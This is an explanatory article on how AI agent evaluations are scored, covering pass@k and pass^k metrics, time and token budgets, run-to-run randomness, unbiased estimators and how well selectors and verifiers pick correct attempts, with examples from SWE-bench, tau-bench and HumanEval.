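# Time budgets, retries and reliability in claims about AI capability

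## What a test of an AI system measures

To evaluate an AI system, testers give it a task, let it work, and check whether the result is correct. Developers use such tests to track progress and decide what to release. Companies use the scores to choose a product, and governments use them to judge whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or do other serious harm. The public usually sees the outcome as one percentage, which depends partly on the system's ability and partly on the testers' choices: how many tries they allowed, how much time and computing each try could use, who picked the answer that counted, and how often the system had to succeed. People who quote the score often leave those choices out, and the field has no settled practice of stating them. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January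 2026 that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

### One coding task, from instruction to score

Most tests relevant to this subject are tests of agents. A language model on its own turns text into more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, searches the model's reply for a command, runs that command on a computer, adds the output to the conversation and prompts the model for its next reply.

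A real task from SWE-bench shows the loop at work. SWE-bench is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with common scoring rules, that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from issues (public requests or bug reports) in twelve Python projects. One of these projects is Django, a popular package for building websites, and its Paginator component splits a long list into pages. A Django user filed an issue asking to be able to loop over a paginator directly and get its pages one after another, and this request became the task.

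The agent receives the text of the issue and a copy of Django's code from before the fix. Nobody tells it which file to change, and the codebases in SWE-bench hold about three thousand files on average, of which the human fix typically touched one or two. So the agent searches for the word "Paginator", opens a file, reads it, edits it, perhaps runs the code, and submits. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes how this loop works in one simple scaffold. If a command takes too long, the scaffold passes the error message to the model and the loop continues. The loop stops when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on cost or on the number of steps. One run, also called an attempt, is everything from the fresh start to the final result.

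A verifier then marks the work. For SWE-bench, the verifier is a set of automated tests, which *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) separates into two kinds. Some tests failed on the old code and must now pass. These typically arrived with the human programmer's fix, so the agent's copy of the code does not contain them. Other tests passed before and must still pass, which catches a change that adds the new feature but breaks an old one. There is no partial credit, so a patch that makes Django's paginator loop correctly but breaks something elsewhere in Django scores zero, the same as a blank submission. The benchmark's score is the percentage of tasks solved.

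In other fields the verifier may be a proof checker, a second model with a marking guide, or a person. A good one looks at what the agent did and ignores what the agent reported. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a travel agent program that ends its run with the message that it has booked the flight: the thing to check is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. (Anthropic's engineers call a run a "trial" and a verifier a "grader".)

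Each run also has to start in a clean environment. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that a later run can benefit from files an earlier one left behind, or fail through no fault of the agent because earlier runs filled the disk. In either case the runs are no longer independent, so it is a mistake to count them as separate tries.

### Why the same agent passes once and fails the next time

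The same agent may get a different result if it attempts the Paginator task again. The obvious reason is random sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens.

Commercial model services can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* starts from this puzzle. Part of the explanation is that computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the arithmetic. That order can change with the hardware and with how many other customers' requests the server is handling at the same time. When two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding error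 can decide between them.

A single different token can change the rest of a run, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of one model on the Paginator task at temperature zero. The model's written reasoning was the same in both for 93 tokens. Then one run planned to search for the Paginator class, and the other planned to check the Django source code. A human reader would take these for the same plan, but the commands that followed were different. One searched a single file whose location the model had assumed, and the other searched a whole directory. The run with the narrow search put the new code in the wrong place, broke the file's syntax and failed. The run with the wide search looked over more of the code, found the right place and passed.

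Small differences between runs can grow larger on longer tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary business software, links the variation between runs to the number of decision points, since an early difference can compound at each one. An agent can also recover by reading an error message and trying something else, but whether it does is partly chance.

An agent's success rate varies from task to task. It may succeed almost every time on one task, about half the time on another and almost never on a third. Any overall score combines these rates into one number.

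### Four conditions behind any score

The number of attempts is easy to state but easy to misread, because testers repeat runs for two different purposes. Averaging several runs gives a steadier estimate of what a single run achieves, while keeping only the best run credits the agent with its luckiest try. *EvoWeb* (2026) tests coding agents on extending a web application over ten successive requests. It put the closed-source models through the whole test three times and averaged their scores, but put the open-source models through it only once. The statement "We ran it three times" could describe either averaging or keeping the best run. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that papers too rarely state how many runs a score is based on.

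A budget is the limit at which an unfinished run is stopped. Testers may set it in tokens, steps, dollars or hours, and these are not interchangeable. A token budget limits how much text an agent may read and write in a run. It has to be large for serious work, because agents often consume hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single run, as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) notes. *EvoWeb* has a cap of 20 turns per request. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Each run could include up to 40 experiments of at most two minutes each and use up to five hours of processor time in total. The five hours did not include the computing that the language model itself used, so an agent could reason at great length without using up any of that time.

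When an AI system makes several attempts at a task, its usefulness depends partly on how one attempt is selected. Ten runs on the Paginator task produce ten versions of the code, and Django can adopt only one. A benchmark that counts the task as solved whenever any of the ten passes in effect uses its hidden tests to select a version, and that selection is always correct by the benchmark's own standard. Someone with a fresh bug has no such tests and must rely on their own reading of the code, a second model's opinion or tests they write themselves. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka sensibly threw out attempts that broke the rules of the task, picked the best of the rest using data that a working team would have, and only then scored the chosen program on a million flights that no agent had seen.

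The required success rate is the condition most likely to go unmentioned, because a percentage score seems to include it already. That percentage might be the average chance that one run succeeds (pass@1), the share of tasks with at least one success in k runs (pass@k), or the share with success in all k runs (pass^k). Another score, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate such as 50% or 80%. Anthropic's engineers describe how the requirement can change while the tasks stay the same. Developers first use a new set of hard tasks to ask "Can we do this at all?", and once the agent has mastered them, they use the same set to check that it "can still do this reliably".

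All four conditions apply to a particular agent, meaning a model together with its scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues stress that the scaffold affects both accuracy and cost, so a score reported for a model measures the model and scaffold together.

### One agent, three honest scores

Suppose a company tests an agent on 100 tasks, with ten runs on each. The agent solves 30 tasks in all ten runs, 60 in exactly five, and 10 in none. From the same results, the marketing department can truthfully announce that the agent solves 90% of tasks, counting every task it solved at least once, and an engineer who has to depend on it can truthfully say that it solves 30% every time. The average success rate for a single run is 60%.

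The table compares this erratic agent with two variations. In the first, the testers halve the agent's budget, and every run on 20 of the 60 coin-toss tasks stops unfinished because those tasks need more steps than the new limit allows. The second is a steady agent that solves the same 60 tasks in every run and never solves the other 40.

| Agent (invented) | Solved at least once in ten runs | Average single run | Solved in all ten runs |
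|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent, full budget | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Erratic agent, half budget | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Steady agent | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A buyer who sees only the average cannot tell the erratic agent from the steady one. The steady agent is much better for unsupervised use, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains why. People can take precautions when failures fall on a fixed and identifiable set of tasks, such as doing those tasks themselves, but not when the failures move around from run to run. The erratic agent is better for someone who can try each task ten times and recognise a good result, because it can then complete 50% more tasks than the steady one.

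Retrying the erratic agent helps only if the user can recognise a good result. A user who runs it ten times and picks an answer at random is back to a 60% success rate.

### Two errors and three questions

A score can overstate what an agent does dependably on one try if the test allows many attempts, a large budget or a flawless selector, and it can understate what the agent can achieve if the limits are tight. In the table, the agent appears unable to solve 20 tasks on the half budget, but it solves them half the time when it has enough budget.

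A test can understate a model's capability through its instructions and settings as well as its budget. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* (2026), tells evaluators to experiment with instructions and settings before they measure a capability, because a model can have abilities that it does not display under default settings. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, also warns that testers who adjust the instructions on the same tasks that produce the final score can end up fitting them to the test, so that the score overstates the model's capability.

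People use test scores to answer three questions, which they routinely confuse. Whether the test conditions are too generous or too tight depends on which question they are trying to answer.

A system's reach is the set of tasks that it can solve at least occasionally. Reach is best measured with many attempts and a large budget, and the invented agent's figure is 90%. For predicting whether the agent will succeed on a single try, the right figure is its average single-run success rate, 60%, provided that the test budget resembles the real one. Its figure for succeeding every time is 30%, which concerns reliability in the narrow sense of how consistently a system succeeds on tasks within its reach. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly. Its definition also covers whether an agent copes with reworded instructions and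 faulty tools, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. But the paper still separates reliability from capability, since a very capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be dependable within its limits.

One genuine success shows that a system can do a task, but even a long string of failures does not show that it can't, because the budget may have been too small or the task may be broken. Anthropic's engineers describe a task whose instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, although the verifier checks only one location. They advise treating zero successes in a hundred runs by a leading model as a likely sign of a fault in the task. A single failure refutes the claim that a system succeeds every time, but ten successes out of ten do not prove it, because the eleventh run could still fail.

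## Counting attempts: success at least once and success every time

Suppose an agent has a fixed chance p of solving a task, and its runs are independent. Pass@1 is then p. The chance of failing k runs in a row is (1 − p)^k, so pass@k, the chance of at least one success, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k runs succeed, pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), is p^k.

A short tutorial, *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), uses the example of an airline agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time. With three tries, the agent fails every time with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so pass@3 is about 97%. It succeeds every time with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, so pass^3 is about 34%. With ten tries, the same agent has a pass@10 above 99.999% and a pass^10 below 3%.

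Runs are not always independent. A server fault, for example, can ruin a whole afternoon's runs. When failures cluster like this, retrying helps less, because the chance of at least one success in k runs is lower than 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that all k runs succeed is higher than p^k.

### Where the measures came from

Pass@k comes from code generation, where a computer can easily test a draft program. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary English, into working C++. The system proposed many translations of each line and searched for a combination that worked. In each trial, it compiled one candidate program and ran it on a few public test cases. The "success rate at B" was the share of problems the system solved within B trials. It was about 25% using only the top translation of each line,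 and 44.7% with 100 trials.

That rule was stricter than today's pass@k because the system had to submit one final program, which then had to pass hidden tests too. The trials also weren't independent, because the best version of the search used compiler errors to decide what to try next.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave pass@k its present form. They tested OpenAI's Codex model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems they wrote by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program passed the tests for 70.2% of them.

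Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100, because a more varied batch of samples is more likely to include a correct one. A developer who publishes a model's best pass@1 and best pass@100 may therefore be reporting results from two different temperatures.

Three years later, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where an agent can't repeat a conversation and keep the best attempt. Agents handled requests such as returning a water bottle or changing a flight, and had to follow the company's written policy. A second language model played the customer. The verifier compared the final state of the company's database with the correct one and checked that the agent had given the customer the necessary information. On the retail tasks, an agent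 using OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was below 25%.

Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1, so the customer could word the same request differently each time. The pass^8 score therefore reflects both how the agent handles those variations and the agent's own randomness.

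### Estimating from a limited number of runs

Testers never know p, so they run the agent n times on a task, count c successes, and use c/n as the estimate of pass@1. Some also substitute c/n for p in the other formulas, as *Pass@k vs Pass^k* does when it gives the formula for pass^k as (c/n)^k. On average, this overestimates pass^k.

A small example shows why. Suppose a task has p = 0.5, so the true pass^2 is 25%, and the testers run it only twice. A quarter of the time they see no success, and the shortcut gives 0%. Half the time they see one success, and it gives 25%. The remaining quarter of the time they see two successes, and it gives 100%. On average, the shortcut gives 37.5%. The error comes from the case with one success, where squaring c/n in effect pairs that success with itself.

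The remedy is to draw k different runs from the n on record. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Then:

- pass@k is estimated by 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k is estimated by C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) counts the choices in which every run succeeded, and C(n − c, k) counts those in which every run failed. When k is larger than the number of runs to choose from, the count is zero. Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that their average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true value. In the two-run case, the estimator for pass^2 gives 0%, 0% and 100%, which average to the correct 25% when weighted by their probabilities.

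Chen and colleagues proved that the pass@k estimator is unbiased, and Yao and colleagues added the corresponding estimator for pass^k. The shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^k underestimates pass@k. Chen and colleagues found that this gap did not fully close even when n was more than five times k.

The shortcut is close to the unbiased estimator when n is much larger than k. If the airline agent succeeds in 70 of 100 runs, the shortcut gives a pass^3 of 34.3% and the unbiased estimator gives 33.9%. With few runs, the difference is large. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents on simulated users, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight trials contains only successes, so the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, while the shortcut gives 16.8%.

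*AgentWorld* then interprets the 2.2% too literally, as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 16.8%, which here matches the shortcut's answer. The unbiased estimator is correct only on average. Ten runs of such an agent might produce seven or fewer successes (an estimate of 0%), eight (2.2%), nine (20%) or ten (100%). Weighted by how often each occurs, these estimates average 16.8%, while the shortcut's average 28.7%. A pass^8 from ten runs is therefore a very poor guide for a single task, whichever formula the testers use. Over a few hundred tasks, the unbiased estimator becomes useful because its errors, unlike the shortcut's, mostly cancel out.

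When testers make exactly k runs, the estimators reduce to counting. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, reports both measures this way and treats them as upper and lower bounds on performance. Its verifier gives partial marks, so it also needs a threshold for a pass, which is set at 0.75. Raising the threshold to 0.90 noticeably changes the ranking of models on pass^3.

### Two suites with the same average

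To score a whole suite of tasks, testers calculate pass@k or pass^k for each task, then average the results. They cannot average the success rates first and apply the formula afterwards, because suites with the same average success rate can have different scores. In an invented example, an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task in suite A, while in suite B it always passes half the tasks and never passes the other half.

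| Invented suite | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50% chance on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| B: half always pass, half never do | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Retrying solves almost every task in suite A but no additional tasks in suite B. Since the two suites have the same average, pass^8 can't be calculated from the average alone. But if the average is m, pass^k must lie between m^k, when all tasks are equally hard for the agent, and m, when the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task. Pass@k must lie between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k. For an average of 50% and eight runs, these limits are too wide to be much use, since pass^8 could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 50%, and pass@8 anywhere from 50% to about 99.6%.

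Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the observed success rate, and averaging over the suite. With enough runs, suite A scores close to 0 and suite B scores 1. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

Real suites fall between the two extremes. With the same 61% chance on every retail task in *τ-bench*, GPT-4o would have had a pass^8 of about 2%. Its actual pass^8 was more than ten times higher, so it must have handled some of the tasks reliably.

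*cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate a desktop computer, comes close to suite B. It ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 tasks. The average run solved 87.2% of them, and counting every task solved at least once in the five runs raised this only to 88.0%. If each task had an 87.2% chance of being solved on every run, five runs would have solved practically all of them.

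*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found much more instability in an agent using the model GLM-5.1. Over five runs of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on 16, so its pass@5 was 97% and its pass^5 was 47%. GLM-5.1 was chosen because it was a mid-range model that was expected to be unstable, so the result doesn't estimate how erratic agents are in general.

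The spread between tasks also determines how quickly further attempts raise the success rate. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that a single Codex sample solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, an average of about 36%. In 100 tries, Codex is almost certain to solve each of the first two but has only a 39% chance of solving the third, so pass@100 over the three is about 80%. If its chance were 36% on every problem, it would be almost certain to solve all three in 100 tries.

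*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the general pattern, using earlier data in which small open models attempted 128 mathematics problems many times each. On any one problem, the chance of still having no correct answer shrinks exponentially, meaning that every further attempt cuts it by the same proportion. The average over the problems improves far more slowly, following a power law, in which each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the shortfall by roughly the same proportion. This happens because a minority of problems have tiny success rates and remain unsolved long after the others.

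In a third invented suite, the agent's chances of success are spread evenly over the tasks, from 0 to 1. Its pass@1 is again 50%, but the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Eight attempts leave 11% unsolved, and reaching 1% takes 99 attempts. In suite A, seven attempts are enough to get below 1%. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same kind of slow improvement for any suite with enough tasks whose success rates are near zero. Forecasting the results of a thousand attempts therefore requires the success rates on the hardest tasks. Those rates take the most runs to measure, since a task with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success looks impossible in most sets of 100 runs.

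### Repeating one task and facing many different ones

Pass^k measures repeated success on the same task, but people often quote it for runs of different tasks. Eight customers in a row normally bring eight different requests. If those requests are random draws from a large suite, the chance that the agent satisfies all eight customers is its average success rate raised to the eighth power. That is 0.4% for both suite A and suite B, even though their pass^8 scores are 0.4% and 50%. Suite B's steadiness helps a company that gives the agent the same job every day, but not one that needs an unbroken string of successes on whatever requests come in.

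Some researchers also use the name pass^k for a different quantity. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) applies it to ten different instances of one type of task, and acknowledges that this departs from Yao and colleagues' usage. One agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 78.7% but completed all ten instances for only 40.6% of task types. An agent could get that result by behaving erratically or by always failing on the same awkward instances. Only repeated runs of the same instance can distinguish these explanations.

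### How far a single-run score moves by chance

Most papers on agents report a pass@1 from one run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology repeated runs to find out how much such a score depends on luck. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and tested each of the six agents at two temperatures, zero and the setting recommended by the model's developers. They ran each of these twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a screened selection of SWE-bench tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

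Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The model DeepSWE-preview scored between 28.8% and 32.4% on the researchers' own simple scaffold. Devstral-2 scored between 60.6% and 66.6% on the same scaffold at temperature zero, so its developers could have published either number after an honest test.

Temperature zero did not make the scores steadier. It delayed the point at which two runs first differed, but for DeepSWE-preview the median moved only from the 5th token to the 56th, still very early in a run that may involve dozens of commands. It also reduced that agent's average score on the simple scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who chooses temperature zero to make results reproducible may therefore get a less capable agent without making the results more reproducible.

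The repeated runs also show how much the choice of measure matters. DeepSWE-preview on the other scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual figures are closer together because even this rather erratic agent nearly always solved or nearly always failed many of the tasks.

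New models and scaffolds are often claimed to gain 2 or 3 points, but such a claim is weak if it rests on single runs. In the KTH data, the median standard deviation between runs of the same configuration was 1.5 points. With that much noise, two single-run scores from identical agents will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, and by 3 points or more about one time in six. A team that tries several worthless changes and publishes the one that scores best will find an apparent improvement even more often.

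More runs help, but detecting small differences takes many of them. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each agent would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. At the median noise level, a 5-point difference takes two runs of the whole benchmark, a 2-point difference takes nine and a 1-point difference takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Detecting a 1-point difference between two agents would take 36,000 attempts at individual tasks, which the researchers acknowledge university groups can rarely afford.

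The range of 2 to 6 points does not apply to every benchmark, because only tasks with an uncertain outcome add noise to a score. In a suite with N tasks and independent runs, the standard deviation of a single-run score is the square root of the average of p(1 − p), divided by the square root of N. For suite A, this is 2.2 points with 500 tasks and 7.1 points with 50. For suite B, it is zero at any size. An agent that solves 95% of 500 tasks cannot have a standard deviation above about one point. The six KTH agents solved between about a sixth and two-thirds of their tasks on average, so their scores had more room to vary. The scores of leading agents on an almost-solved benchmark will vary less, but the differences that their developers advertise are likely to be smaller too.

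Newer tests show that chance remains a substantial factor with current models. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which gives agents 100 tasks in a simulated workplace, attributes 21% of the variation in pass rates to differences between identical runs and 18% to the strength of the model. The largest share, 36.5%, comes from particular models being good or bad at particular tasks.

A ranking can be stable even when scores vary between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which has agents speed up existing software, tested eight agents over three rounds. The leading agent's score ranged from 32.7% to 40.2%, but it came first every time, and the weakest agent always came last. Only closely ranked agents in the middle of the table swapped places.

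Buyers usually have to choose between agents of similar ability, and a few runs are not enough to tell those apart. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay experiment, six combinations of agent and model made 52 runs each. When the researchers compared combinations using three runs of each, they ranked the weaker one higher between 28% and 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart properly would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Still, the best program that followed the rules out of three attempts was reliably better than the program from a single attempt.

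## Choosing the right answer among many attempts

Pass@k assumes someone can recognise the successful attempt. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), a small OpenAI model wrote eight patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. The paper describes the share of tasks with at least one good patch as a measure of coverage, "not a deployable selection rule".

### What each way of choosing needs

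| Who or what chooses | What must be available at the time of use |
|---|---|
| A perfect check | A procedure that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a proof checker |
| The task's own tests | Tests that somebody wrote for this task before it had a solution |
| Majority vote | Many attempts whose answers can match, such as numbers |
| A model as judge | A model that can tell good work from bad on this kind of task |
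| A human reviewer | A competent person with time to read the candidates |

The tests an agent writes for a new bug may be wrong. During an evaluation, testers can give the agent a perfect check by telling it whether its answer was correct, which is called oracle feedback.

Majority voting takes little computation beyond generating the answers and needs no judge, but it favours whichever answer the model produces most often. If a model gets a hard problem right once in fifty tries and repeats the same mistake in most of the others, voting will select the mistake. Voting also works badly when the same answer can take many forms. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes agents that operate websites by proposing several next actions at each step and taking the most common one. On the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, success fell from 22.6% with one proposal per step to 15.1% with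 twenty, probably because different wordings of the same action split the vote. On WebArena-Lite, ten proposals raised success from 38.8% to 43.2%, and twenty brought no further gain.

### From 250 patches to one

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case for repeated attempts. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 independent attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. It solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt (pass@1) and 56% in at least one of the 250 attempts (pass@250). The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%, so a cheap model appeared to have overtaken it.

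The comparison is uneven, though, because the system that scored 43% submitted one patch per task, while the 56% holds only if someone can pick the right patch out of 250. The patches were picked using the same tests that determined the score.

Brown and colleagues' mathematics experiments show how hard it can be to choose a correct answer without such tests. A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. The researchers then tried to choose one answer per problem by majority vote, by the score of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and by a combination of the two. Over the same range, the method that gained most raised the share of problems answered correctly only from 40.5% to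 41.4%, even though the extra attempts included correct answers to more problems.

Even a task's own tests can be unreliable. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of tasks had flaky tests, which can pass and fail the same patch on different runs, so an unsound patch may pass by luck. Brown and colleagues report similar results with those tasks removed. Tests can also be too strict. In CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems, 35 of the 122 problems that the researchers could check had a supposedly correct solution that failed the tests. One reason this happens on benchmarks built from real projects, according to OpenAI, is that the original programmers wrote their tests to validate one specific change, so another valid solution may fail them.

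When retries are available, wrongly accepting a bad answer does more damage than wrongly rejecting a good one, because it ends the search and leaves the user with the bad answer. If a good answer is rejected, a later correct attempt may still be accepted.

### The arithmetic of a faulty check

In response to enthusiasm for retrying, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) focused on wrong answers that pass the check. They argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (earlier titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*) that no amount of retrying can make an accepted answer more trustworthy than the check allows.

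Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, and a system keeps trying until the check accepts something. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, then out of 100 attempts the check accepts all 30 right answers and 7 of the 70 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right 30 times out of 37, or 81% of the time. On a harder task with a 2% chance per attempt, the check accepts 2 right answers and 9.8 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only 17% of the time. Allowing more retries changes neither figure, because each new attempt has the same chance of being right and goes through the same check.

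Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the effect of a limited number of attempts. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and f the share of wrong answers that the check accepts. If the check accepts every right answer, the chance that it accepts any given attempt is s = p + f(1 − p). After up to N attempts, the user has a right answer with probability (p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N). The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the chance that the check has accepted anything at all. With f at 10%, the results are:

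| Chance per attempt | Attempts allowed | At least one would be right | User gets a right answer | User gets a wrong answer | User gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 30% | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| 30% | 10 | 97% | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2% | 1 | 2% | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| 2% | 10 | 18% | 12% | 59% | 28% |
| 2% | 100 | 87% | 17% | 83% | 0% |

On the hard task, pass@100 is 87%, but the user gets a right answer only 17% of the time. Retrying mostly turns visible failures into wrong answers that pass the check. For accepted answers to be as trustworthy on the hard task as on the easy one, the check could let through only about one in 210 wrong answers.

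Stroebl and colleagues measured how often wrong programs pass the tests in HumanEval, the set of short Python problems released with Codex. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to establish which of those programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often than stronger models'. For several weak models, an accepted program was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could have made them as accurate as that single attempt.

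The paper also examines how many attempts are worth making when accepting a wrong program does harm. When that harm was four times as large as the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free computing. As the table shows, the easy problems are solved within a few tries, and on the hard problems that remain, most of the programs the check accepts are wrong. When the harm was large enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

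This is strong evidence about weak tests but weaker evidence against retrying in general, because most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests. For some models, the best number of attempts was much higher when errors did little harm.

A check's error rate also depends on which model's work it is checking. Iyengar reanalysed Stroebl and colleagues' data and found that HumanEval's original tests accept 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are less trustworthy, because GPT-4o writes so few wrong programs that its accepted programs are still more often correct. A check's error rate should therefore be measured again for each new model.

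Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analyzed eight model judges' verdicts on answers to 500 MATH problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single randomly chosen judge accepted 51% of wrong answers, and a majority vote of nine such calls accepted 53%. The 10% in the worked example is generous by comparison. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine calls instead of one raised the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points.

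### Formal proof, where the ceiling disappears

If f is zero, the ceiling in Iyengar's formula rises to 100%. Proof checkers come as close to zero as anything in use. A checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, and Stroebl and colleagues treat it as an oracle, so any proof it accepts counts as correct. Pass@k is then exactly the success rate the user gets. A proof found on the ten-thousandth attempt is as valid as one found on the first, and the failed attempts use only computing time.

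Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write Lean proofs for 130 formalised mathematics problems. GPT-4o did better when both models had one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts the smaller model solved more problems than GPT-4o had with one. This comparison fairly reflects what each model could deliver, because any user, not only the testers, could have used Lean to identify the successful proofs.

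Somebody still has to translate the problem into Lean's language. A person who understands the problem then has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

### How much selectors recover for coding agents

Most software work has some checks but no perfect one. A simple way to rate a selector is to score its pick, a random pick and a perfect pick from the same set of attempts. Dividing the selector's improvement over the random pick by the perfect pick's improvement gives the share of the possible gain that the selector recovered.

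*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways to choose among 16 attempts per task. In the best one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the codebase and wrote a checklist for the fix, and GPT-5 marked each patch against it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare attempts in pairs. The method averages all the marks the judge might give, weighted by probability, because taking only the most likely mark produced a tie in 27% of comparisons. The paper tested the method on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

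| Attempts and benchmark | Candidates per task | Random pick | Selector | Perfect pick | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified (Raghavendra and colleagues) | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified (Raghavendra and colleagues) | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5, Terminal-Bench V2 (Kwok and colleagues) | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
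| Three different models, SWE-bench Verified (Kwok and colleagues) | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

Selection clearly helps, but these selectors score 6 to 11 points below a perfect pick. In the first two rows, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged patches from small, much weaker Qwen models, so part of the improvement may come from the stronger models' knowledge of how to fix the bug. Someone with access to those stronger models could have asked them for the patch instead.

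In the last row, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each produced one candidate. Opus alone scored 76.8%, so choosing among the three gained 1.4 points over always taking Opus's patch.

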